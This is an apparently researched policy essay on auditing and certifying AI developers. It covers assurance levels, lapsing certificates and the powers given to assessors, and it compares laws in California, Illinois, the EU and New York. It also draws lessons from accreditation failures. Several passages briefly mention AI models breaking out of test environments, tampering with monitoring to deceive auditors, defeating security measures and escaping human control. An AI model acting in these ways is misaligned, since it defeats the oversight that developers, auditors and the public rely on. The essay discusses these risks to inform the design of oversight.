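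Suppose there is a 10% chance each month of a change that invalidates a finding. The chance that the finding still holds is about 53% after six months and about 28% after a year. A customer who reads the certificate just before an annual check would see no sign of this decline.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate avoids some of this problem because it covers procedures, which change more slowly than models. Anthropic's management certificate still has meaning after several model releases since January 2025, including Claude Opus 4.7, but it lasts because the certifier never made a finding about any particular model.

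Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check by how fast the thing being checked changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automatic monitoring for the settings that developers change most often.

### Four levels of assurance

An outsider also needs to know how far to trust an auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and tie each to the work done and the errors that could still go unnoticed. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

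| Level | Typical work | What an auditor could conclude | What could still escape notice | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months on one system, with some internal information | That standard tests revealed no glaring problem | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and some monitoring | That the developer's own tests can be reproduced and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
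| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | That no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records, with short-notice inspections | That the developer complied even if it tried hard to cheat | Completely new ways to evade detection | Possibly late 2027 |

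Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

METR's work inside Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, because Anthropic may withhold model architecture and AAL-3 requires full access. Apollo's work at OpenAI lasts long enough for AAL-2 but is narrower than that level requires. These comparisons use only the published terms, and what an assessor sees in practice may differ.

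An honest audit can also fail against a dishonest client because auditors at AAL-2 assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them. PIP's managers would have violated both assumptions. Short-notice inspections of the kind planned for AAL-4 could have caught PIP, but a simple check of its purchases could have too, so detecting fraud doesn't always require a higher level.

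An AAL measures the auditor's confidence in its conclusion, not the developer's safety. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. A company that advertised "AAL-3" without the conclusion could mislead customers into mistaking a thorough examination for a good result.

### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding should state the assumptions on which it depends and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For example, an auditor might find that a model gives little useful help with cyberattacks, assuming that it has no internet access and that customers can't fine-tune it. If the developer then gave it internet access, the finding would lapse until somebody tested the new version. At AAL-3, automated monitoring would alert auditors to such changes.

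Below that level, auditors would depend largely on the developer to report changes, and a developer about to lose its certificate has a strong incentive to call a change minor. But if any change ended the certificate, a developer that adjusts its instructions several times a week would almost never hold one, and customers would soon ignore lapses.

The assessor and developer could reduce this conflict by agreeing in advance on which changes count. UK AISI's examples would be a reasonable start, because a new tool or a fine-tuning service is easier to identify than a "material" change in risk. The agreement would also have to cover developments outside the company, which the developer may not be the first to notice. Customers would then need a public page showing whether the certificate is still in force, which version it covers and when someone last checked it, because a copy of the original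 certificate would not show later changes.

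## Powers: what follows from a pass, a failure or a refusal

An assessor's refusal matters to a developer only if something depends on the approval, such as a sale, a lawsuit or permission to release a model. These consequences also affect how much outsiders learn, because they influence which developers apply and whether they fix faults first.

Suppose an outsider is 80% confident that a developer meets a standard, then notices that the developer has no certificate. The certifier passes 95% of applicants that meet the standard and 10% of those that don't, and it keeps refusals secret. If both kinds of developer are equally likely to apply, the outsider's confidence should fall to the level in the table.

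| Share of developers that apply | Confidence in a developer without a certificate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 79% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 100% | 18% |

In a voluntary scheme that few developers join, a missing certificate is almost no evidence of a fault. The drop from 39% to 18% also shows how much a small exemption can weaken a compulsory scheme. If 10% of developers are allowed to stay out, outsiders can't tell an exempt developer from one the certifier refused.

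A developer that loses nothing by failing has little reason to prepare properly. But when a refusal would delay a product worth billions, the assessor will come under great pressure to pass it. Regulators may also hesitate to use extreme penalties, as Gujarat's pollution regulator did when it saved its harshest measures for the worst polluters. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators need a range of measures, from persuasion and warnings up to the loss of a licence. In their view, companies respond to persuasion and warnings because they know the regulator can do something harsher.

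### Five different powers

Suppose an assessor suspects, a week before release, that a model can break out of its test environment. With the power to demand evidence, the assessor can get the monitoring logs even if the developer objects. With the power to withhold approval, it can refuse a certificate, but this delays the release only if a law or an important customer requires one. The power to withdraw approval lets it act on faults it discovers later. A right or duty to report to the state means a regulator hears of the problem even if the developer ignores it. Only the power to directly stop a release keeps the model from the public.

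Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for this last power in June 2026. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes his essay, which compared frontier models to aircraft and called for regulation to block or reverse the release of any model that failed high safety standards. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, outside evaluators would examine a developer's models and publish any disagreement with the developer's view of the risk.

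It makes sense for one person to evaluate the system and another to decide what to do about the finding. An evaluator who doesn't make the decision is under less pressure and can report a fault more freely. A public official can then weigh the danger against the drawbacks of delay and answer for the choice. But the official must understand the finding and be willing to act on it.

The table compares the main AI arrangements.

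| Arrangement | Who must take part | Who receives a bad finding | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No developer | The developer | Nothing automatic |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The developer and two state offices, with a summary for the public | The state can read the report and decide whether to act |
| EU AI Act, notified-body route | Providers of some biometric systems and some products | The provider, with refusals reported to the supervising authority | The provider can't lawfully sell the system |
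| EU code for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign, for their riskiest models, with exceptions | The European Commission | The Commission can demand changes, impose fines or restrict the model |
| White House Accord | No developer | A committee of the company's own board | The company decides |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring tools | The public, as a summary | Nothing automatic, whatever the result |

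### How California's SB 813 lost its reward

Under the original 2025 version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems. Certified developers would have had a legal defence against some claims for personal injury and property damage.

Such a reward would probably have attracted many applicants, but developers with serious faults expect the most lawsuits, so they have the most to gain from legal protection. If failing developers were three times as likely as conforming ones to apply, approval from the strict certifier would raise an outsider's confidence that a developer conforms from 80% to 93%, instead of 97%. Developers would also have had a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier, and people harmed by a wrongly certified system could have lost their compensation.

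By July 2026 the bill no longer included the legal defence. It proposed a seven-member state commission to write two kinds of standard, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would have applied the more demanding standard. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every field that uses AI. In late August McNerney removed the commission and both kinds of standard. BSA (2026), a letter from the software industry's trade association, welcomed these changes but still opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

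The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider each IVO's technical expertise, independence and management of conflicts of interest. Developers may pay IVOs at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

The framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, so no developer has to hire an IVO. Applicants to become IVOs propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could examine the same model differently and reach different conclusions. California will therefore approve assessors without having settled what an AI system must do to satisfy them.

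IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, governance and funding. These reports don't have to cover the developers they examined, so an IVO could find a dangerous fault, tell the developer and still file a complete report that doesn't mention the fault.

The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. But BSA warned that a state designation "can itself convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public", and a disclaimer on a website may do little to prevent that. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, was arguing against the bill, but its warning is plausible because visitors took TRUSTe's narrow privacy seal as a sign of general honesty even without government backing.

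### An audit in court

If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 treats the fact that an audit took place as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A California developer could therefore present an audit as evidence that it was careful, but the court could still find the developer liable. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm guide on Mondaq, says that the exact meaning of this wording is unclear and that an audit may count in the developer's favour.

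The clause could also work against a developer. If an audit found a fault in March and the developer left it alone until an accident in June, the injured person would want the jury to see the report. A cautious lawyer might then advise the developer not to commission an audit, or to choose an assessor that writes vague reports. The clause's effect depends largely on whether courts consider what an audit found. If they consider only that it took place, a developer would benefit from buying even an undemanding audit.

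BSA also pointed out that the clause applies to audits that follow a standard "identified" under the law, but the law doesn't specify who identifies one or how. It feared that companies would commission audits defensively, in case a court held the lack of one against them. It wanted the law to state that not having an audit could not by itself establish fault.

This request would protect companies that have good reasons not to buy an audit, such as small firms whose tools can do little harm. It would also remove one of the few disadvantages of avoiding assessment. If courts did treat a missing audit as a sign of carelessness, careful developers would be more likely to get one, so outsiders could infer more from the lack of one.

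### California's registry of auditors

SB 813's companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors registered with the state may carry out a "covered" AI audit, which examines the internal controls needed to comply with California law. A laboratory that tests whether a model can plan a cyberattack may therefore not need to register, unless the test is part of such an audit.

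Registered auditors may not examine their own earlier work or take on a client if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must give the client a signed report covering the audit's scope, results and limits, and keep their records for at least ten years. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. The study of credit analysts who inflated the ratings of their future employers suggests that the longer ban would have been useful.

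Under AB 1405, members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. These penalties apply only to auditors. Developers don't need approval under AB 1405, so they don't lose any if an auditor reports serious faults.

### What California's advisers proposed in November

Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), citing AI agents that had defeated security measures and apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI. The order moved the deadline for IVO criteria forward to 1 May 2027 and the auditor registry forward to 2027. He also asked a group of experts whether outside assessors should work on site at frontier developers, and whether they should verify developers' safety plans and risk assessments.

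The Government Operations Agency wrote the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the four experts and the state's emergency services office. On audit standards, it recommends that the state set baseline requirements and that developers be required to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the requirements into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). This would correct the biggest weakness of SB 813, under which the state might never learn of a fault.

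The answer on embedded evaluators seems to have been less specific. The governor's announcement calls for continuous oversight, and UA.News reports that IVOs would have "sufficient access" to models, but neither mentions a requirement to station evaluators in developers' offices. An assessor could test models continuously from elsewhere and still have no chance to talk informally with worried employees.

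The report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, so that developers no longer hire their own auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told state senators that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Assignment by the state would address that pressure more directly than SB 813's rule on fees. Another recommendation is a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing for researchers. If audits stayed voluntary, the surcharge would give developers another reason to avoid them.

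The most drastic recommendation would let state officials order a developer to shut down a model immediately. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to lift the order once the danger had passed.

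An assessor's warning would matter much more if a regulator could act on it within hours by ordering the model shut down. But a shutdown comes too late for some harms. Stopping a model doesn't undo a break-in, and a company can't switch off a copy that someone has already stolen. The state could also order shutdowns too readily, and a mistaken order might cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model.

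California needs new legislation for all of this. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state has a good chance of passing it, because the legislature returns on 7 December and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. But Wiblin is campaigning for the plan, and the legislature's record on audits is less encouraging. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 in 2025 to satisfy opponents. The audits were due to start in 2030. By July 2026 legislators had proposed audit duties in several other bills, but California had enacted none of them.

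### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois legislators passed an outside audit requirement, which California had avoided. SB 315 applies to developers that make large general-purpose models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and from 2028 an outside auditor must check each year whether they have complied with the law. The auditor has a right to see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, so a developer can't lawfully prevent an unwelcome finding by withholding records.

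The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

SB 315 covers so few companies that outsiders can list them all. If they know that a frontier developer earns more than $500 million, they can expect to find an audit summary on its website. If there isn't one, the developer is likely late or has broken the law. In a voluntary scheme, the developer might instead have decided that an audit wasn't worth the money.

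The developer still writes its own risk plan, subject to the law's requirements, so an auditor may find fault more easily with a developer whose plan is strict than with one whose plan is lax, as under ISO/IEC 42001. SB 315 also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which accountants have but frontier AI assessors mostly don't. The first reports may therefore be good evidence that developers followed their plans but poor evidence that their models are safe.

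### The EU's two routes to approval

The AI Act comes closest to making an outsider's approval a condition of sale, though only for some systems. Its Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use, including education, employment, credit, policing and border control. Biometrics is the only one of the eight where the provider may need a notified body. Providers in the other seven assess their own systems, declare that they conform and put them on the market. AI in a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through that product's usual procedure.

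A notified body has strong powers where it is involved. It can demand the training and test data, run its own tests and, when nothing else is enough, get access to the model. If it refuses a certificate, the provider can't lawfully sell the system. It must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the fault in time. If the provider substantially changes the system, the system needs a new assessment.

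Finishing the delayed European standards would reduce compulsory outside assessment of biometric systems. A provider may assess its own system if it fully applies harmonised standards, but must use a notified body if those standards don't exist or it has applied only part of them. The EU reasons that a precise standard leaves less room for judgement, but a provider can still misapply one, just as PIP used a different gel from the correct one specified in its design file.

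Self-assessment under the AI Act still gives outsiders more assurance than an ordinary company promise. The provider must keep technical documents that authorities can demand, and it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller firms). A declaration backed by such a fine may be more credible than a voluntary certificate whose holder risks nothing, if authorities check often enough for the fine to matter.

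Providers also initially decide whether their system is high-risk. A system used in one of the listed areas is exempt from the main duties if it doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow administrative task. The provider must document its reasons, and authorities can overrule it and fine it for deliberately avoiding the rules. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

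None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The EU had planned to introduce most of them in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Missing standards delay a compulsory scheme more than a voluntary one, because a compulsory approval can't work until somebody has settled what it requires.

### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

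General-purpose models come under different rules, which don't involve notified bodies or certificates. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose "systemic" risks, in addition to their own tests. The companies report the results to the Commission's AI Office.

The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. The second exception is sensible while only a few hundred people do this work, but it could also reward a developer that offered so little money or access that no good evaluator accepted. To prevent this, the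 Commission would need to know what terms the developer offered, not just that its search failed.

The code does not give evaluators a veto. The Commission can request information, arrange its own evaluation with independent experts and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. An evaluator's report could lead to a model being blocked, but only if the Commission agreed that this was justified.

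### The White House Accord

The companies that signed the one-page White House Accord on 29 September 2026 promised four layers of checks. They would monitor their models, have an internal team test the controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The National Law Review points out that the accord imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. It doesn't require anyone to publish the audit reports, and it doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor or what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

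On 3 December the companies agreed dates for four of these goals, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still calls the agreement a "nonbinding accord". The companies agreed that by 31 December they would hire an auditor, form an internal team and announce a process for controls that prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The fourth commitment is weaker, as they only "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters (2026).

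Outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has announced an auditor. This has some value because six prominent companies made the same promise with the same deadline, and any that missed it would stand out. But once all six have hired auditors, the public will have no similar way to compare the audit results. An auditor could report a serious fault to the board, the board could accept management's explanation, and the company could still truthfully tell customers that it had undergone an independent audit.

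US consumer law offers limited protection, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company would take a legal risk by advertising an audit it had never commissioned, but the risk would usually be much smaller if the audit was real but undemanding.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. However, the law lets companies decide whether it applies to them.

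The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

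For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. If all 391 employers had been using tools covered by the law, more than 95% would have been breaking it.

The researchers couldn't conclude this, because the city covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer could decide that its recruiters merely glance at the scores, and therefore publish nothing. A company with no audit on its website might use no such tool, use an exempt one or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

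Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be reasonably fair by this measure, but the published results can't show that, because employers with bad results had the strongest reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

The penalties were also small. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, though each day of unlawful use counts separately. Suppose an audit costs $20,000, and an employer expects a 5% chance each year of being caught and having to pay $100,000. Ignoring the law would then cost $5,000 a year on average, a quarter of the cost of the audit. Publishing a bad ratio could also lead to a lawsuit.

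The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, and in about two years it had received only two about these tools. Candidates often can't know that software scored them, and three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls about such tools to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

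The word "potential" matters because the comptroller's staff were also unsure which tools the law covered. Even so, the gap between 1 and 17 suggests that the department was missing a lot. Local Law 144 was compulsory, but for an outsider it worked much like a voluntary scheme with 5% uptake.

The AI Act's exemption for low-risk uses could cause a similar problem, although authorities can demand a provider's reasons for claiming the exemption and the fines are far larger. Illinois is in a better position because revenue is harder to dispute than how much a score influenced a recruiter.

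### What compulsion adds and what it costs

Voluntary schemes can start sooner than mandatory ones. AWS announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate less than a year after the standard appeared, and the White House Accord calls for auditors within about three months of signature. Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, and California won't ban unregistered auditors until 2029. Because models are improving quickly, a modest check early on may be more useful than a thorough one two years later. Voluntary schemes also give assessors practice, an argument Anthropic made in 2024, when it wanted developers and governments to try out testing schemes before deciding what the law should require.

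Supporters of voluntary standards also say that such standards are easier to revise. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, warned California's legislators that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before anyone applied them. That is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes, but not to make the tests optional. A law can require an annual audit and leave an expert body to update what the auditor checks, which is roughly what California's advisers proposed in November.

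The more serious objection to compulsory audits is that companies will do the least they can. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors may find it harder to win support for deeper changes when a company takes part only to satisfy the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries more about voluntary tests that companies stage to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Their concerns apply to different companies. A developer that already wants to find its faults may become more guarded when a regulator will read the report, while one that only wants good publicity won't look for faults unless it has to.

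Evidence from the chemical industry supports Bauer-Kahan's worry. In 1988, four years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the American chemical industry's association adopted a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. The American programme originally had neither outside certification nor serious penalties for members that broke its rules. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. The White House Accord includes outside auditors, but it also lacks serious penalties.

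Compulsory checks can improve safety. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with similar workplaces that it could have chosen but didn't. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the chosen workplaces fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26%. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than the studies of companies that volunteered for safety certificates. However, the inspectors worked for the state and could issue fines, so the result supports compulsory assessment with real penalties more than it supports a law like New York's.

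Legislators who want compulsory AI audits also have to decide whether to require the audits first or train the auditors first. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that auditing AI was premature because the profession was "virtually non-existent". When California tried to build the profession first through SB 813, BSA objected that the state should decide where audits were necessary before creating a system for auditors. Both objections have some merit, but a legislature that accepted both could not start with either step.

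Illinois limits the problem by requiring audits only from a few very large companies and giving them until 2028 to prepare. Starting with frontier developers is reasonable because they can afford to pay and the public has the most to lose if they refuse to be audited. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most basic level of audit would cost at least $300,000. If audits were compulsory for everyone, that would be trivial for OpenAI but could bankrupt a small firm that sells scheduling software. A voluntary certificate is probably enough for such a firm, provided its customers don't assume that every competitor without one has failed.

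## Oversight: who checks the certifiers

Schellman examined Anthropic's procedures and issued a certificate, but hardly anyone who relies on that certificate can check Schellman's work. A customer can't see which records Schellman's auditors skipped or how many weak applicants they passed, and so has to trust the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which accredited Schellman and answers to other accreditors. This oversight helps only if someone can discover a lax approval and penalize the body responsible.

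### How a certifier gets accredited

Accreditors follow an international standard, so the steps are similar in most countries. A certifier applies for accreditation for a particular kind of work, such as certifying AI management systems, and submits its procedures, its rules on conflicts of interest and its auditors' qualifications. The accreditor reviews these documents, visits the certifier's office and reads a sample of client files to see whether the evidence supports the certificates. Its assessors also watch the certifier's auditors carry out real audits, a step called witnessing. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation. The accreditor returns for regular checks and repeats the full assessment at least every five years.

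When assessors find a fault, they usually give the certifier a deadline to correct it. If the certifier doesn't correct it in time, the accreditor can restrict the accreditation to fewer fields, suspend it or withdraw it. A suspended certifier can't issue new accredited certificates in the affected fields.

Accreditors check one another through peer evaluation. Every few years, a team from accreditors in other countries reads an accreditor's files and watches its assessors at work. Accreditors that pass join an international agreement to recognise each other's decisions, so a customer in Germany or Japan can rely on an accreditation from ANAB.

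### Weaknesses in accreditation

Certifiers pay their accreditors, just as developers pay certifiers, so accreditors have the same conflict of interest. EU law limits this conflict by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body, which can't make a profit or compete with those of other member states. The United States has several accreditors, and a certifier that finds one too strict can apply to another.

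Peer evaluators have a different reason to be lenient, because the accreditor they evaluate this year may later help evaluate them. American accounting firms used to review each other similarly. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, by Deloitte.

Witnessing has the same weakness as a planned hospital inspection. The auditors know they are being watched, so the accreditor learns how well they can work, but not how well they usually work. Reading old files gives a better idea of that, although the certifier wrote them.

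Accreditors seldom withdraw an accreditation entirely. Withdrawal harms the certifier's honest clients as well as the certifier, because they must find a replacement, and the harm is greatest when the certifier is large. This gives accreditors a reason to accept another promise to improve instead. Withdrawals could also be uncommon because most certifiers are good. Outsiders can rarely tell which explanation is right, because accreditors don't usually publish their assessment reports.

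In voluntary schemes, a certifier can avoid accreditation. ISO doesn't issue certificates, and in most countries any firm can sell one that mentions ISO/IEC 42001. A standard's owner can refuse to recognise certificates from unaccredited certifiers. The owner of the labour standard SA8000 does this, according to a note on a certificate from the Italian certifier CISE (2026). But this protects only customers who know to look for an accreditor's name.

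### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is the first international standard for certifiers of AI management systems. It supplements the general rules for certifiers and specifies what their auditors must know about AI. Before that, each accreditor had to decide for itself whether an auditor with a background in quality management was competent to audit an AI developer. AWS and Anthropic obtained their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before the new standard was published.

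BSI (2025) presented 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It said hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, and that many of them also developed AI. BSI sells accredited certification and would gain if customers avoided unaccredited rivals, but its concern about developers that also sell assurance is reasonable.

The new standard doesn't change what a 42001 auditor examines, and competent auditors can still be lenient. Auditors in Gujarat apparently knew how to measure pollution even when they reported it falsely.

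### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi. Many died because the exits were locked and the windows barred. Weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard that covers health and safety as well as wages, working hours and child labour.

Anyone who relied on the certificate was depending on several organisations. Social Accountability International (SAI), an American non-profit, had written the standard. Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), which had started as a department of SAI, accredited RINA. The New York Times reported in December 2012 that RINA had left the factory inspection to a local firm, Renaissance Inspection and Certification Agency. The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount chain.

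RINA (2018) defended the certificate, saying that the factory had complied with SA8000 at the time of a two-stage audit about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards appeared to show substantially different conditions. A manager could have locked the doors after the audit, but it is harder to believe that bars were added to the windows in that time. Outsiders cannot check this, because RINA says it cannot release the audit report for legal reasons. If RINA is right, a certificate meant to last three years was no longer accurate within about two months.

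Each organisation could hold another responsible. The local firm had inspected the factory but didn't issue the certificate. RINA issued it based on that firm's visits. SAAS had approved RINA's system for certifying factories, not this factory. KiK could say that it had relied on an internationally recognised certificate.

RINA reviewed the case together with SAAS, and says SAAS then significantly revised the standard, especially on fire safety. A stricter standard may well have helped other factories. But the joint review made SAAS, the accreditor that should have been supervising RINA, its partner, and both had reasons to prefer an explanation that blamed the wording of the standard or the factory's owners. RINA's statement doesn't mention any penalty, and in August 2026 SAAS still listed RINA among its accredited certifiers.

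In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire in connection with an extortion demand. A fire-safety requirement should protect workers whatever the cause of a fire, including arson. The disaster had a far more visible financial cost for KiK, the buyer that had relied on the certificate, than for RINA, the certifier that had issued it. KiK agreed in 2016 to pay more than $5 million in compensation. A complaint against RINA to the Italian government's contact point for the OECD, which mediates such disputes, ended without a signed agreement.

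### The allegations against Delve

Channel Insider's *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps* reports that in March 2026 an anonymous author called Deepdelver accused Delve, an American start-up that uses AI to automate compliance work, of inventing evidence and misleading hundreds of clients. Delve helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses how well a company protects its customers' data. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* describes claims that Delve generated identical audit reports and sent the certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputed the accusations and said the reports resembled each other because the industry uses standard templates. Neither article cites an official finding, so the claims remain unproven.

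Shared templates could explain why audit reports describe their methods in identical words, but not why tests at different companies gave identical results. An overseer that collected every report could check for such results in an afternoon. A client can't, because it sees only its own report.

### America's audit regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, as CFO Dive recounts. Until then, the big firms had reviewed each other's audits of listed companies. An accounting firm must now register with the PCAOB before it can audit one. The PCAOB can fine a firm or its staff, bar individuals from public-company audit work and cancel a firm's registration. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its rules and budget. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a levy on public companies and brokers,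 so it doesn't depend on fees from the firms it inspects.

The PCAOB inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and must publish a report each time. Inspectors review selected parts of an audit, such as the work on revenue, rather than redoing all of it. They look for audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors examined 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025, choosing most because they looked risky and some at random. The table gives the share they found deficient.

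| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on PwC. The PCAOB can therefore fault a firm for poor work before any investor loses money, which is a strength of the system. Companies can also use the inspection results to compare auditors. No AI certifier publishes anything similar about its work.

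The law forbids the PCAOB to publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls unless the firm fails to correct them within 12 months, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. In the spring of 2026, the PCAOB released parts it had withheld from two older reports because the faults they described had not been corrected in time. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix faults within the year, but investors may rely on those firms in the meantime without knowing about the faults.

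Inspections also depend on firms not knowing which audits the PCAOB will choose. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection and reviewed the work again before the inspectors came. Some of the information came from people KPMG had hired from the PCAOB.

There is fairly good evidence that this kind of oversight improves audits. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 reforms, and that they had done worse work than those who stayed. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, including auditors based in countries that didn't allow PCAOB inspections. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

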